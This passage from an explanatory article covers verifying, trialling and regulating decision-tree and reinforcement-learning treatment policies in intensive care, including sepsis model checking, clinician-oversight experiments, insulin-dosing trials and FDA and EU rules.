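The check finds one fault, in the second leaf. Moving the venous threshold from 4 to 5 removes it, and a second check would prove that no fault of this kind remains. A test on past records could easily miss the fault, because only 661 of the 984,269 data points in Festor and colleagues' study were in the dangerous situation. A random sample of 1,000 points would contain fewer than one of these on average.

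Checking a tree with eight leaves and eight measurements takes at most 64 comparisons of ranges for each forbidden action. Boosted ensembles are harder to check because their output depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion possible combinations, although many are contradictory. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) presents a tool for checking ensembles and suggests that trees may suit safety-critical uses better than neural networks where verification matters.

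The softmax function in a learned clinical tree never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a policy that picks actions at random according to its leaf probabilities would fail every check. The hospital would have to set a limit, such as 1%, on the probability of an unsafe action, or always use the most likely action. The check also applies only to the displayed tree, which has single thresholds. If the full soft tree makes the recommendations, a proof that the displayed tree is safe does not show that the policy in use is safe.

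In Pace and colleagues' recurrent tree, the thresholds move with the patient's history, but only within fixed limits. In the earlier temperature example, the gate's constant was −0.6, the temperature weight was 1.2 and the history number had a weight of 1. Because the history number always lies between −1 and 1, the threshold always lies between 36.7 and 38.1 °C. A program can check this whole range at once, which covers every possible history but may also flag cases that no real history would produce.

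### Penalties and hard rules

The original AI Clinician had no hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions, which the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes as a potential safety hazard. To address this, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of the four forbidden actions, then retrained the policy.

Clinicians had taken a forbidden action at 21,489 data points. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, and the version retrained with a penalty did so at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The penalty therefore helped only a little. A learned policy can still recommend a forbidden action if the estimated reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty. Blocking the action with a rule, or editing the tree leaves that recommend it, would bring the number to zero.

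But blocking these actions outright could also harm patients. Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, mostly in patients who were otherwise fairly well, perhaps because they judged treatment unnecessary. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure, which doctors maintain with vasopressors. Festor and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but they acknowledge some dying patients probably remained. A safer design would withhold the recommendation in these situations and ask a doctor to decide.

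### What a check of single decisions leaves open

A proof about a tree applies to the readings the tree receives, which may differ from the patient's true values. If a faulty sensor shows an arterial pressure of 61 when the true value is 54, even the repaired version of the invented fluid tree withholds fluids from a patient who may need them. A checking program can allow for errors of a known size by enlarging the dangerous box. With errors of up to 7 mmHg, the box would have to include readings up to 62, and the third leaf would fail the check. Averaging the readings within a time step can also hide a low pressure.

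The definition of danger used to test a policy can also be wrong. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg in sepsis, but according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, it is becoming clear that a single target does not suit all patients. A tree can satisfy a safety rule and still treat someone badly because the rule has the wrong threshold.

The check also doesn't cover harm that builds up. A policy that gives 200 mL of fluid an hour stays below the maximum dose in Festor and colleagues' table, which starts above 240 mL an hour. After 50 hours the patient has received 10 litres, though no single decision was forbidden. If little of the fluid has left the body, the patient is now in the situation the fourth rule was meant to prevent.

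### Following a policy through time

To check a sequence of decisions, a program also needs a model of how the patient responds. It starts with a range of possible values for each patient measurement, splits these possibilities into groups using the tree's decision rules, and uses the model to calculate which values each group could have at the next time step.

Suppose patients start with a blood pressure between 62 and 70, and the tree's rule is to give a vasopressor when pressure is below 65. In this invented model, pressure rises by 5 to 10 over the next hour with the drug and falls by 0 to 4 without it.

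| Hour | Possible pressures at the start | After the drug (below 65) | After no drug (65 or higher) | Possible pressures at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 to 70 | 67 to 75 | 61 to 70 | 61 to 75 |
| 2 | 61 to 75 | 66 to 75 | 61 to 75 | 61 to 75 |

The range stops growing after the first hour, so the hourly readings cannot fall below 61 however long treatment lasts. The proof fails if any patient responds to the drug differently than the model assumes.

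This method has worked mainly on small control problems. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) applied it in *VESPA* to trees that balance a pole on a moving cart. They selected six policies with nearly perfect average scores and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For one policy, they found failures from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions. An ordinary test with 1,000 starts would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

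Bastani and colleagues, who developed VIPER, left open the problem of repairing such errors automatically. König and colleagues trace each failure back to earlier positions and retrain the tree from there. On a second task, driving a car out of a valley, this method produced a provably successful policy in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 when the extra training used ordinary starting positions. On the pole task, it raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. Most of the pole runs ended because the checking program ran out of memory, even though the problem has only four variables.

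Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, point out that a system can be safe at every time step but leave the safe range in between. In the blood-pressure example, the pressure could drop to 50 and recover before the next hourly reading. Their method uses equations for how the system changes to calculate its whole path between decisions. They also prove that no program can determine in every case whether a tree policy keeps a system safe over unlimited time, even if the system is very simple.

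### A sepsis policy checked with COOL-MC

The closest medical application uses a finite list of patient states instead of boxes. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, studied ICU-Sepsis, a public model built from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. The model has 717 states, including an added starting state, and its actions are the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every next state.

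COOL-MC is a program that calculates exact probabilities in such a model, a technique known as *probabilistic model checking*. If p(s) is the probability of survival from state s under policy π, then

p(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · p(s′)

where p is 1 for the survival state and 0 for the death state. There is one equation for each state, and solving them together gives the answer for the whole policy.

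Gross illustrates the idea with a small model. From the first state, one treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. Patients in the second state survive with probability 0.8, so the overall survival probability with this treatment is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The other treatment leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so its survival probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Every policy therefore has a survival probability between 0.32 and 0.86.

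In the ICU-Sepsis model, the survival probability is between 0.633 and 0.8751 under any policy. Whatever the treatment, at least 53% of patients reach a state in the lowest quarter for blood pressure, and at least 44% reach one in the highest quarter for organ failure.

The upper limit is a useful check on estimates from records. Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the original AI Clinician at 99.5. If survival scores +100 and death −100, as is common in this research, a value of 99.5 means almost every patient survives. In ICU-Sepsis, which was derived from the same database with the AI Clinician's data-processing steps, no policy achieves a survival rate above 87.5%. The two calculations do not cover exactly the same patients or choices, but the gap is another reason to distrust the estimate.

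Gross then trained a neural network to copy the best policy and refined it by reinforcement learning. During refinement, a *shield* replaced any action that was not among the best with one that was. The finished policy reached the maximum survival probability of 0.8751, as expected, because the training had used the correct answers. COOL-MC could also calculate how patients were treated under the policy. About 22% of patients survived without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, and 54% received the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point.

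The more worrying result was that, of the 47 measurements the policy received for each state, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Alternatively, because the network received only a fixed set of patient profiles, it could have used the fluid dose mainly to tell them apart. In either case, the policy could fail with a real patient who matches none of the profiles. If the policy were a tree, a reader would see the repeated tests of the previous fluid dose without any special analysis.

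COOL-MC could check an ordinary tree in the same way, because it needs only the action for each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes a related method for policies that give a probability for each action, as many trees do. Neither method directly handles a policy with memory, but Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state. For a recurrent tree with eight leaves and fixed history vectors, each state would also record the last leaf, or that there was none, giving at most 717 × 9 = 6,453 states. If the history vector could take any value, the states could not be listed this way.

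All these results are exact for the model, but it is uncertain whether they hold for patients. The model's probabilities come from one hospital's treatment records from 2001 to 2012, so they include the confounding in those records. They also depend on how the researchers grouped patients into states. Gottesman and colleagues found that repeating such a grouping can change most of a learned policy's recommendations. ICU-Sepsis's developers say that nobody should use it to guide medical practice.

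### Trees that audit another model

A tree can also help to examine a policy that is not a tree. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) used trees to find where the outputs of three black-box models differed from clinicians' decisions. In ECMO, a machine outside the body takes over work from the heart or lungs. The data covered 78 children at a Dallas hospital, with an average of 215 hours per child.

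The models predicted hourly changes in four quantities, including the concentration of oxygen supplied. TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on many artificial tables of data, performed best. It generally identified changes better than a boosted ensemble and a simpler neural network, and its probabilities were more accurate.

For each hour, the team calculated the disagreement

d = |y − p|

where y is 1 if the clinician acted and 0 otherwise, and p is the model's predicted probability of that action. They then trained a tree with at most three levels of gates to predict d from the patient's state. For TabPFN and the oxygen setting, one leaf covered 986 hours in which the oxygen concentration was above 36% and had recently changed little. The average disagreement there was 0.11.

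A model could produce that figure even if its probabilities were correct. If clinicians change a setting in 6% of hours and the model correctly predicts 6% every time, the average disagreement is 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.11. The tree may have found hours in which clinicians' decisions are harder to predict. Averaging y − p with its sign kept would be a better test, because the result is close to zero when the probabilities are right.

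The actions are uncertain too, because the records did not list them. The team inferred an action whenever a quantity changed by more than a set amount in an hour. This makes sense for the oxygen setting, which staff control. But the other three quantities were the oxygen and carbon dioxide levels in the child's blood and the child's oxygen saturation. These can change because the child gets better or worse, so part of the "disagreement with clinicians" may be a failure to predict the course of the illness.

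An audit tree lets a hospital keep a more accurate model and have a short list of situations to review. The tree does not explain what the model does in those situations, and the hospital cannot use its leaves to prove that a forbidden action never occurs. The tree also misses any mistake that the model shares with clinicians, such as the fault that Ren and Liao looked for.

Using a tree as the policy avoids these problems, though it may be less accurate. The ECMO study did not include an ordinary single tree, so it is unclear how much accuracy would be lost. A hospital could also reverse the roles, using a small tree as the policy and a stronger model to audit it. The tree would need another gate in situations where the stronger model predicts clinicians' decisions much better than the tree does.

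### Hazard analyses and safety cases

Engineers in fields such as railways and nuclear power start from what could go wrong and work back to the design. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, did this for a reinforcement-learning policy that recommends fluids and vasopressors. They mapped the steps of sepsis care, identified hazards at each step, and derived requirements for the model. Their main example was a sudden change in vasopressor dose.

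This hazard depends on two decisions in a row, so a policy that considers only the patient's current state has no way to avoid it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and Lawton, 2020) had pointed out this problem in earlier sepsis policies. Trees may be especially prone to it. Schilling and colleagues note that a tree can give very different actions for two similar states, whereas a neural network's continuous output usually changes gradually. If a tree gives a high dose below a pressure of 65 and none above it, readings of 64, 66 and 64 would start the drug, stop it and start it again. One remedy is to make the previous dose an input and let each leaf change the dose by at most one level. The box method could then check this limit directly.

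The results of a hazard analysis are used in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for a tree might claim that the policy never leaves an arterial pressure below 55 untreated, and the list of checked leaves would support that claim. It would also need evidence about sensors, missing values and the length of the time steps to show that the tree receives the right pressure. Published safety cases for readable tree policies in intensive care are hard to find, and the sepsis examples all concern reinforcement-learning models.

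A safety case also has to cover how doctors use the advice. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that arguments focused on the AI function do not fully address how clinicians work with it. In Jia and colleagues' design, the doctor proposes a dose before seeing the recommendation and then makes the final decision, which makes it possible to measure how much the advice changes the doctor's decision.

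In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors can serve as this last check on unsafe advice. In a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 intensive-care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses, saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, and said whether they would stop it if it were about to take effect automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

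The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for senior help count as stopping them. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, so relying on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations can remove some of a good policy's benefit. The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations more often than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations when a recommendation was unsafe.

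The original AI Clinician recommended one of the four forbidden actions at about 2% of data points. If doctors stopped 83% of these, they would still carry out a forbidden action about once in every 290 recommendations. The true rate could well be higher, because the unsafe advice in the simulation involved extreme doses and the doctors had no time pressure.

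## Trials, use at the bedside and regulation

No published trial appears to have tested a learned decision-tree policy of this kind on patients, and there is no sign that any hospital uses one in routine care. The evidence for *POETREE* and for Matsson and colleagues' arthritis trees comes from past records. Zhang and colleagues say they meant their 19 decision regions to help clinicians understand treatment options and did not set out to develop a bedside policy.

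Neural networks and other complex policies have rarely been tested in prospective trials either. Of the 50 offline reinforcement learning studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three included a prospective trial in people, two used a simulator and 45 relied on past records alone. None of the 50 is listed as a tree policy. The review excluded studies that only copy clinicians, so a tree trained that way could have been tested in a trial that the review did not cover.

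One of the 45 studies, published by Kalimouttou and colleagues in 2025, concerns when to start vasopressin, a drug for raising blood pressure, in septic shock. A rule for this decision could be simple enough to put into words. The study used four sources of hospital records, but it too was retrospective.

### Three learned policies tested on patients

| Decision | Patients | Design | Main result |
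|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose in type 2 diabetes | 16 | Five days in hospital, no control group | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Strength of brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease | 4 | Short supervised sessions, compared with constant stimulation | 20% to 55% less energy, with mostly similar symptoms |
| Exercises for incontinence after prostate surgery | 16 | Three months, no control group | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

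Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report the insulin trial in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They used records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to train one neural network to predict a patient's glucose and another to choose insulin doses. In the trial, doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommended doses. The share of time that patients' glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61% on the first day to 86% on the last, while time below that range barely changed. But these patients had come into hospital to get their glucose under control, and many would probably have improved with any competent doctor. The trial had no control group, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from the software rather than from being in hospital.

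None of the 16 patients in the trial had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level, but so small a trial is weak evidence of safety. If the true risk were 17%, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 16 patients would have it.

The brain-stimulation trial had a better comparison but even fewer patients. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) tested policies that adjusted an implanted stimulator every two seconds, based on the last 20 seconds of brain activity. The policies could set any strength from zero up to the level the patient's clinicians had chosen. Most differences in symptoms between the learned policies and constant stimulation were not statistically significant, and the team concluded that the two worked about equally well. But each version of the policy ran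 for only about one and a half to three hours per patient in total, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

The team's method of collecting training data is more instructive for tree policies. At first, a program chose the stimulation strength at random within limits that were safe and acceptable to the patient. Random choices cannot depend on how ill the patient is, so these data avoid the confounding that affects hospital records. Random treatment would be unacceptable for a patient in septic shock, but it may be possible when doctors consider several options equally good.

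The team also trained a much smaller network to copy the full one, which cut the work for each decision from more than 120,000 multiplications to about 400. They did this to save time and battery power rather than to make the policy readable. A tree with three levels of gates would need three comparisons, but nobody has shown that such a tree could control the stimulator as well.

The third trial is the only one that used trees. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, built an app that adjusts pelvic-floor exercises, drinking and toilet visits. The app uses XGBoost, which combines many trees, so it has no single readable rule. A clinician reviews uncertain recommendations. Median leakage in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams over three months. Incontinence after prostate removal typically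 lasts 3 to 12 months, so some of the men would have improved anyway. Fan and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

### A randomised trial of insulin advice

The strongest evidence for a learned treatment policy comes from a follow-up by the Shanghai group. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested what appears to be the same insulin system on 149 people with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals. They randomly assigned 75 patients to doses recommended by the software and 74 to doses chosen by senior doctors with more than ten years' experience in endocrinology. Treatment lasted five days.

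The trial tested whether the software was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 6 percentage points of time in the target glucose range.

| | Software | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time slightly below the range (3.0 to 3.9 mmol/L) | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Mean glucose before breakfast | 7.3 mmol/L | 7.9 mmol/L |

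The estimated difference in time in range was 2.7 points in favour of the software, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The interval excludes a loss of 6 points, so the software met the non-inferiority test, but the trial did not show that it was better. A non-inferiority trial provides firmer evidence than the brain-stimulation study's non-significant differences, because a small trial with a wide interval would have failed.

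A doctor reviewed each recommendation on the morning round, so the trial tested the software together with a doctor. It also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, infections or planned surgery. Most intensive-care patients would fall into at least one of those groups. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, includes this trial but warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different technologies, from dose advice to automatic insulin delivery. Success with one of these technologies is therefore little evidence that another works, and even weaker evidence that a tree recommending vasopressors would work.

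### What it means when doctors accept the advice

Doctors in the randomised trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%), but doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward stopped more than a quarter of even the safe recommendations.

Differences between the settings could explain much of the gap. The insulin advice covered the next 24 hours and concerned a familiar drug, whereas the simulation included deliberately extreme doses. Still, a 98.9% acceptance rate could mean that the advice was nearly always good or that the doctors had stopped checking it. If eight of the 760 recommendations had been dangerous, the rate would be the same whether the doctors rejected those eight or rejected eight harmless ones and accepted the dangerous ones.

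Doctors also seem to accept the software more as they use it. In an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, endocrinologists judged the software's plans at the bedside and again at least two weeks later. The share of plans they would adopt rose to 77.5% the second time, and the team attributes the rise to growing trust. The 14 doctors in the later feasibility trial rated the system 4.3 out of 5 for safety. Neither result shows whether the doctors would have noticed a bad dose.

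A better test would include some recommendations that experts know to be wrong, as Festor and colleagues' experiment did. Their explanations were not decision trees, so a hospital could repeat the experiment with trees, showing one group only the recommendation, another the path through the tree and a third the whole tree.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

The insulin system reached patients in stages, and a tree policy could follow a similar route.

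| Stage | Patients | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases from the original hospital | 40 | Compared the software's doses with those of 15 doctors |
| Past cases from another hospital | 45 | Asked experts to choose between the software's plan and the treating doctor's, without knowing which was which |
| Live hospital system | 20 | Let endocrinologists judge the advice at the bedside |
| Feasibility trial | 16 | Treated patients for five days under supervision |
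| Randomised trial | 149 | Compared the software with senior doctors |

In the first stage, an expert panel set the reference dose. The software's doses differed from it by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with 4 to 7 years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. In the second stage, the experts preferred the software's plan about 65% of the time. Both stages measure agreement with experts, so they can reveal whether a policy is unreasonable but not whether it improves on expert care.

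With a tree, reviewers can judge individual cases and also read the thresholds, question them and have the policy changed. Over several rounds of such review, Zhang and colleagues responded to clinicians' comments by adding measurements and concentrating on patients with an arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. The gain over current practice, estimated from past records, grew from 0.15 to 0.37 on the study's scale.

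A tree for intensive care would also need *silent running*, in which the software works on live patient data but clinicians don't see its advice. Past records contain results that staff corrected or entered hours later. Silent running uses only the data available at the time, so it can reveal late blood results, wrong units and missing values. The team can count how often the tree had all the data it needed and how often its recommendation differed from the doctor's decision. This stage can't show whether the tree benefits patients, because its advice doesn't affect their care.

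The next step would be a small pilot in which doctors see the decision tree's advice but make every decision themselves. Before it starts, the hospital should decide what would stop it, such as any case where a doctor followed a recommendation that an independent reviewer considers dangerous.

A trial large enough to show that a policy saves lives would be very hard to run. For two equal groups with death rates p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

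7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Matsson and colleagues' most-common-treatment policy for sepsis had an estimated survival gain of 1.3 percentage points, from about 85.8% to 87.1%. Confirming a gain of that size would take around 11,000 patients in each group.

Because the tree is readable, doctors who treat patients in both groups of a trial may learn its thresholds and apply them to the control patients, which would hide any benefit. Assigning whole wards instead of individual patients avoids this, but patients on one ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. The number of patients required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 100 patients per ward and ρ = 0.01, the trial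 would need about twice as many patients.

A first trial should therefore measure an outcome that the decision affects more directly. For an antibiotic tree, this could be the number of days on antibiotics, with deaths and untreated infections as safety checks. For a scan tree, it could be the number of scans and the time to diagnosis.

### What can change after installation

A policy that passes a trial can still fail later or elsewhere. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists transfer between health systems, secure connection to patient records and legal responsibility among the main obstacles. The insulin system illustrates the problem of transfer. It learned from hospital patients who all received standard meals, and Wang and colleagues say it would have to take diet and exercise into account for people at home.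 A new hospital should repeat silent running even if the tree has passed a trial somewhere else.

A tree can show whether a missing result matters. Suppose a patient reaches a point in the tree that tests creatinine, but the laboratory has not yet reported it. The software can follow both branches. If both lead to antibiotics, the recommendation stands without the result. If they differ, the software can display that the decision depends on creatinine, so the doctor knows which test to chase. Filling in an average value without telling the doctor would hide that dependence.

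The hospital, its equipment or its patients may change while the tree stays the same, a problem called drift. In the earlier example, 31% of patients are above the 37.4 °C threshold if temperatures follow a bell curve. If the hospital buys thermometers that read 0.3 °C higher, 45% will have readings above it, although nobody is sicker. A weekly count of the patients reaching each leaf would show this jump. If the tree copies clinicians, the hospital should also compare each leaf's stated prescribing rate with the current one, since a new guideline can change what clinicians prescribe without changing which patients reach the leaf.

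The antibiotic tree shown in Pace and colleagues' paper matched 76% of clinicians' decisions. In a 20-bed unit where each patient needs a decision every four hours, a message at every disagreement would interrupt clinicians about 29 times a day. It would be better to show the tree only when a doctor asks for it or when the leaf's probability is very high, though the second option helps only if the probabilities are accurate.

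Once doctors use a tree, its advice affects the records used to check and retrain it. Suppose doctors withheld antibiotics from 60% of the patients in one leaf, so the tree recommends withholding them. If doctors follow this advice 95% of the time, that figure will be 95% when the tree is retrained on the new records. The recommendation will look far more certain without any new evidence that it is right. The new records will also contain too few treated patients to evaluate giving antibiotics.

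A successful alert can look like a mistake in the records, because treatment may prevent the event it predicted. If 30 of 100 flagged patients would have developed circulatory failure without early treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases, only 15 alerts will appear correct. Retraining the model on these records could teach it to stop flagging patients who need treatment.

To limit these effects, the hospital has to record which version of the tree was running, what it recommended, whether the doctor saw the advice and what the doctor had already planned. Gao and colleagues could reuse the data from each monthly visit because they knew which controller had set the stimulation. Withholding the advice from some wards, or choosing at random between options that doctors consider equally good, would preserve a fair comparison.

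### US rules on decision support

In the United States, the main question is whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from the definition, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from January 29, 2026. It is guidance and not binding law, but the four conditions below come from the law itself. The software must:

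- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments
- display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms and test results
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement
- let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software

Software that fails any one of these conditions is a device. The FDA's examples show where tree policies might fall.

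| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Suggests several options for intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests | Not a device, if staff can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, age and other conditions | The same |
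| Drafts that plan but also analyses brain scans | Device |
| Warns of deterioration using hourly heart rate and oxygen readings | Device |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device |

A readable tree helps most with the fourth condition. One of the FDA's examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation, as they could with a tree. It also fails the condition because doctors do not know exactly what information it uses or whether the validation data were independent of the training data. A tree diagram would not fully provide either piece of information, so the developer would also have to describe the data, training and test results in plain language and flag missing inputs.

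The FDA expects recommendations to rest on information whose meaning the intended user can understand. An ordinary tree that tests "antibiotics yesterday" meets this expectation, but the history vector in a recurrent tree would be hard to defend because it consists of eight unnamed numbers.

Even a readable tree does not meet the fourth condition if it supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also points to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth in 2026 but still has not defined "time-critical". A tree for vasopressors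 in septic shock would almost certainly count as time-critical. An antibiotic tree is less clear, since only some infections can wait for a test result.

Intensive-care trees may also fail the first condition. The FDA treats repeated measurements from a monitor as a pattern, but generally not occasional readings, such as blood pressure at a clinic visit. A tree that uses hourly heart rate or its trend therefore probably counts as a device, even if every gate is easy to read.

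The Alzheimer's scan tree has a better chance of exemption because its decisions are months apart. To qualify, it would have to take the hippocampal volume from a report instead of measuring the scan itself. Showing only "scan" could still count as directing the doctor's judgement. Showing both options in order, with the reasons for each, would fit the third condition better.

The developer of a product that counts as a device has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Research follows a separate route. For example, the brain-stimulation team obtained an FDA investigational device exemption and approval from Duke University's ethics board before testing its policies on patients.

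### EU rules on medical devices and AI

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to guide the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients is generally a medical device, and most such software needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The regulation has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so a scan tree that is not regulated as a device in the United States could still need approval in Europe.

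The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It applies to developers and to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals. The Act's definition of AI includes even a three-leaf tree if it was learned from records, but generally excludes a computer protocol that only carries out rules written by people.

The dates changed in 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, that law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates:

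| High-risk AI | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices, including software that is itself the device, from the later date. Until then, a tree policy sold as a medical device has to meet the device rules but not these requirements.

Those requirements may change again before they apply. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that AI-enabled medical devices are still classed as high-risk, but that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate them mainly under the device rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 law also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent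 protection.

A readable tree should make some of the European requirements easier to meet. A reviewer can check its thresholds, staff can see why it gave a recommendation, and a program can list every case in which it would recommend a forbidden action. The developer would still need clinical evidence that the tree is safe and works for its intended patients. No tree policy for treatment decisions in intensive care yet has that evidence from a prospective trial.
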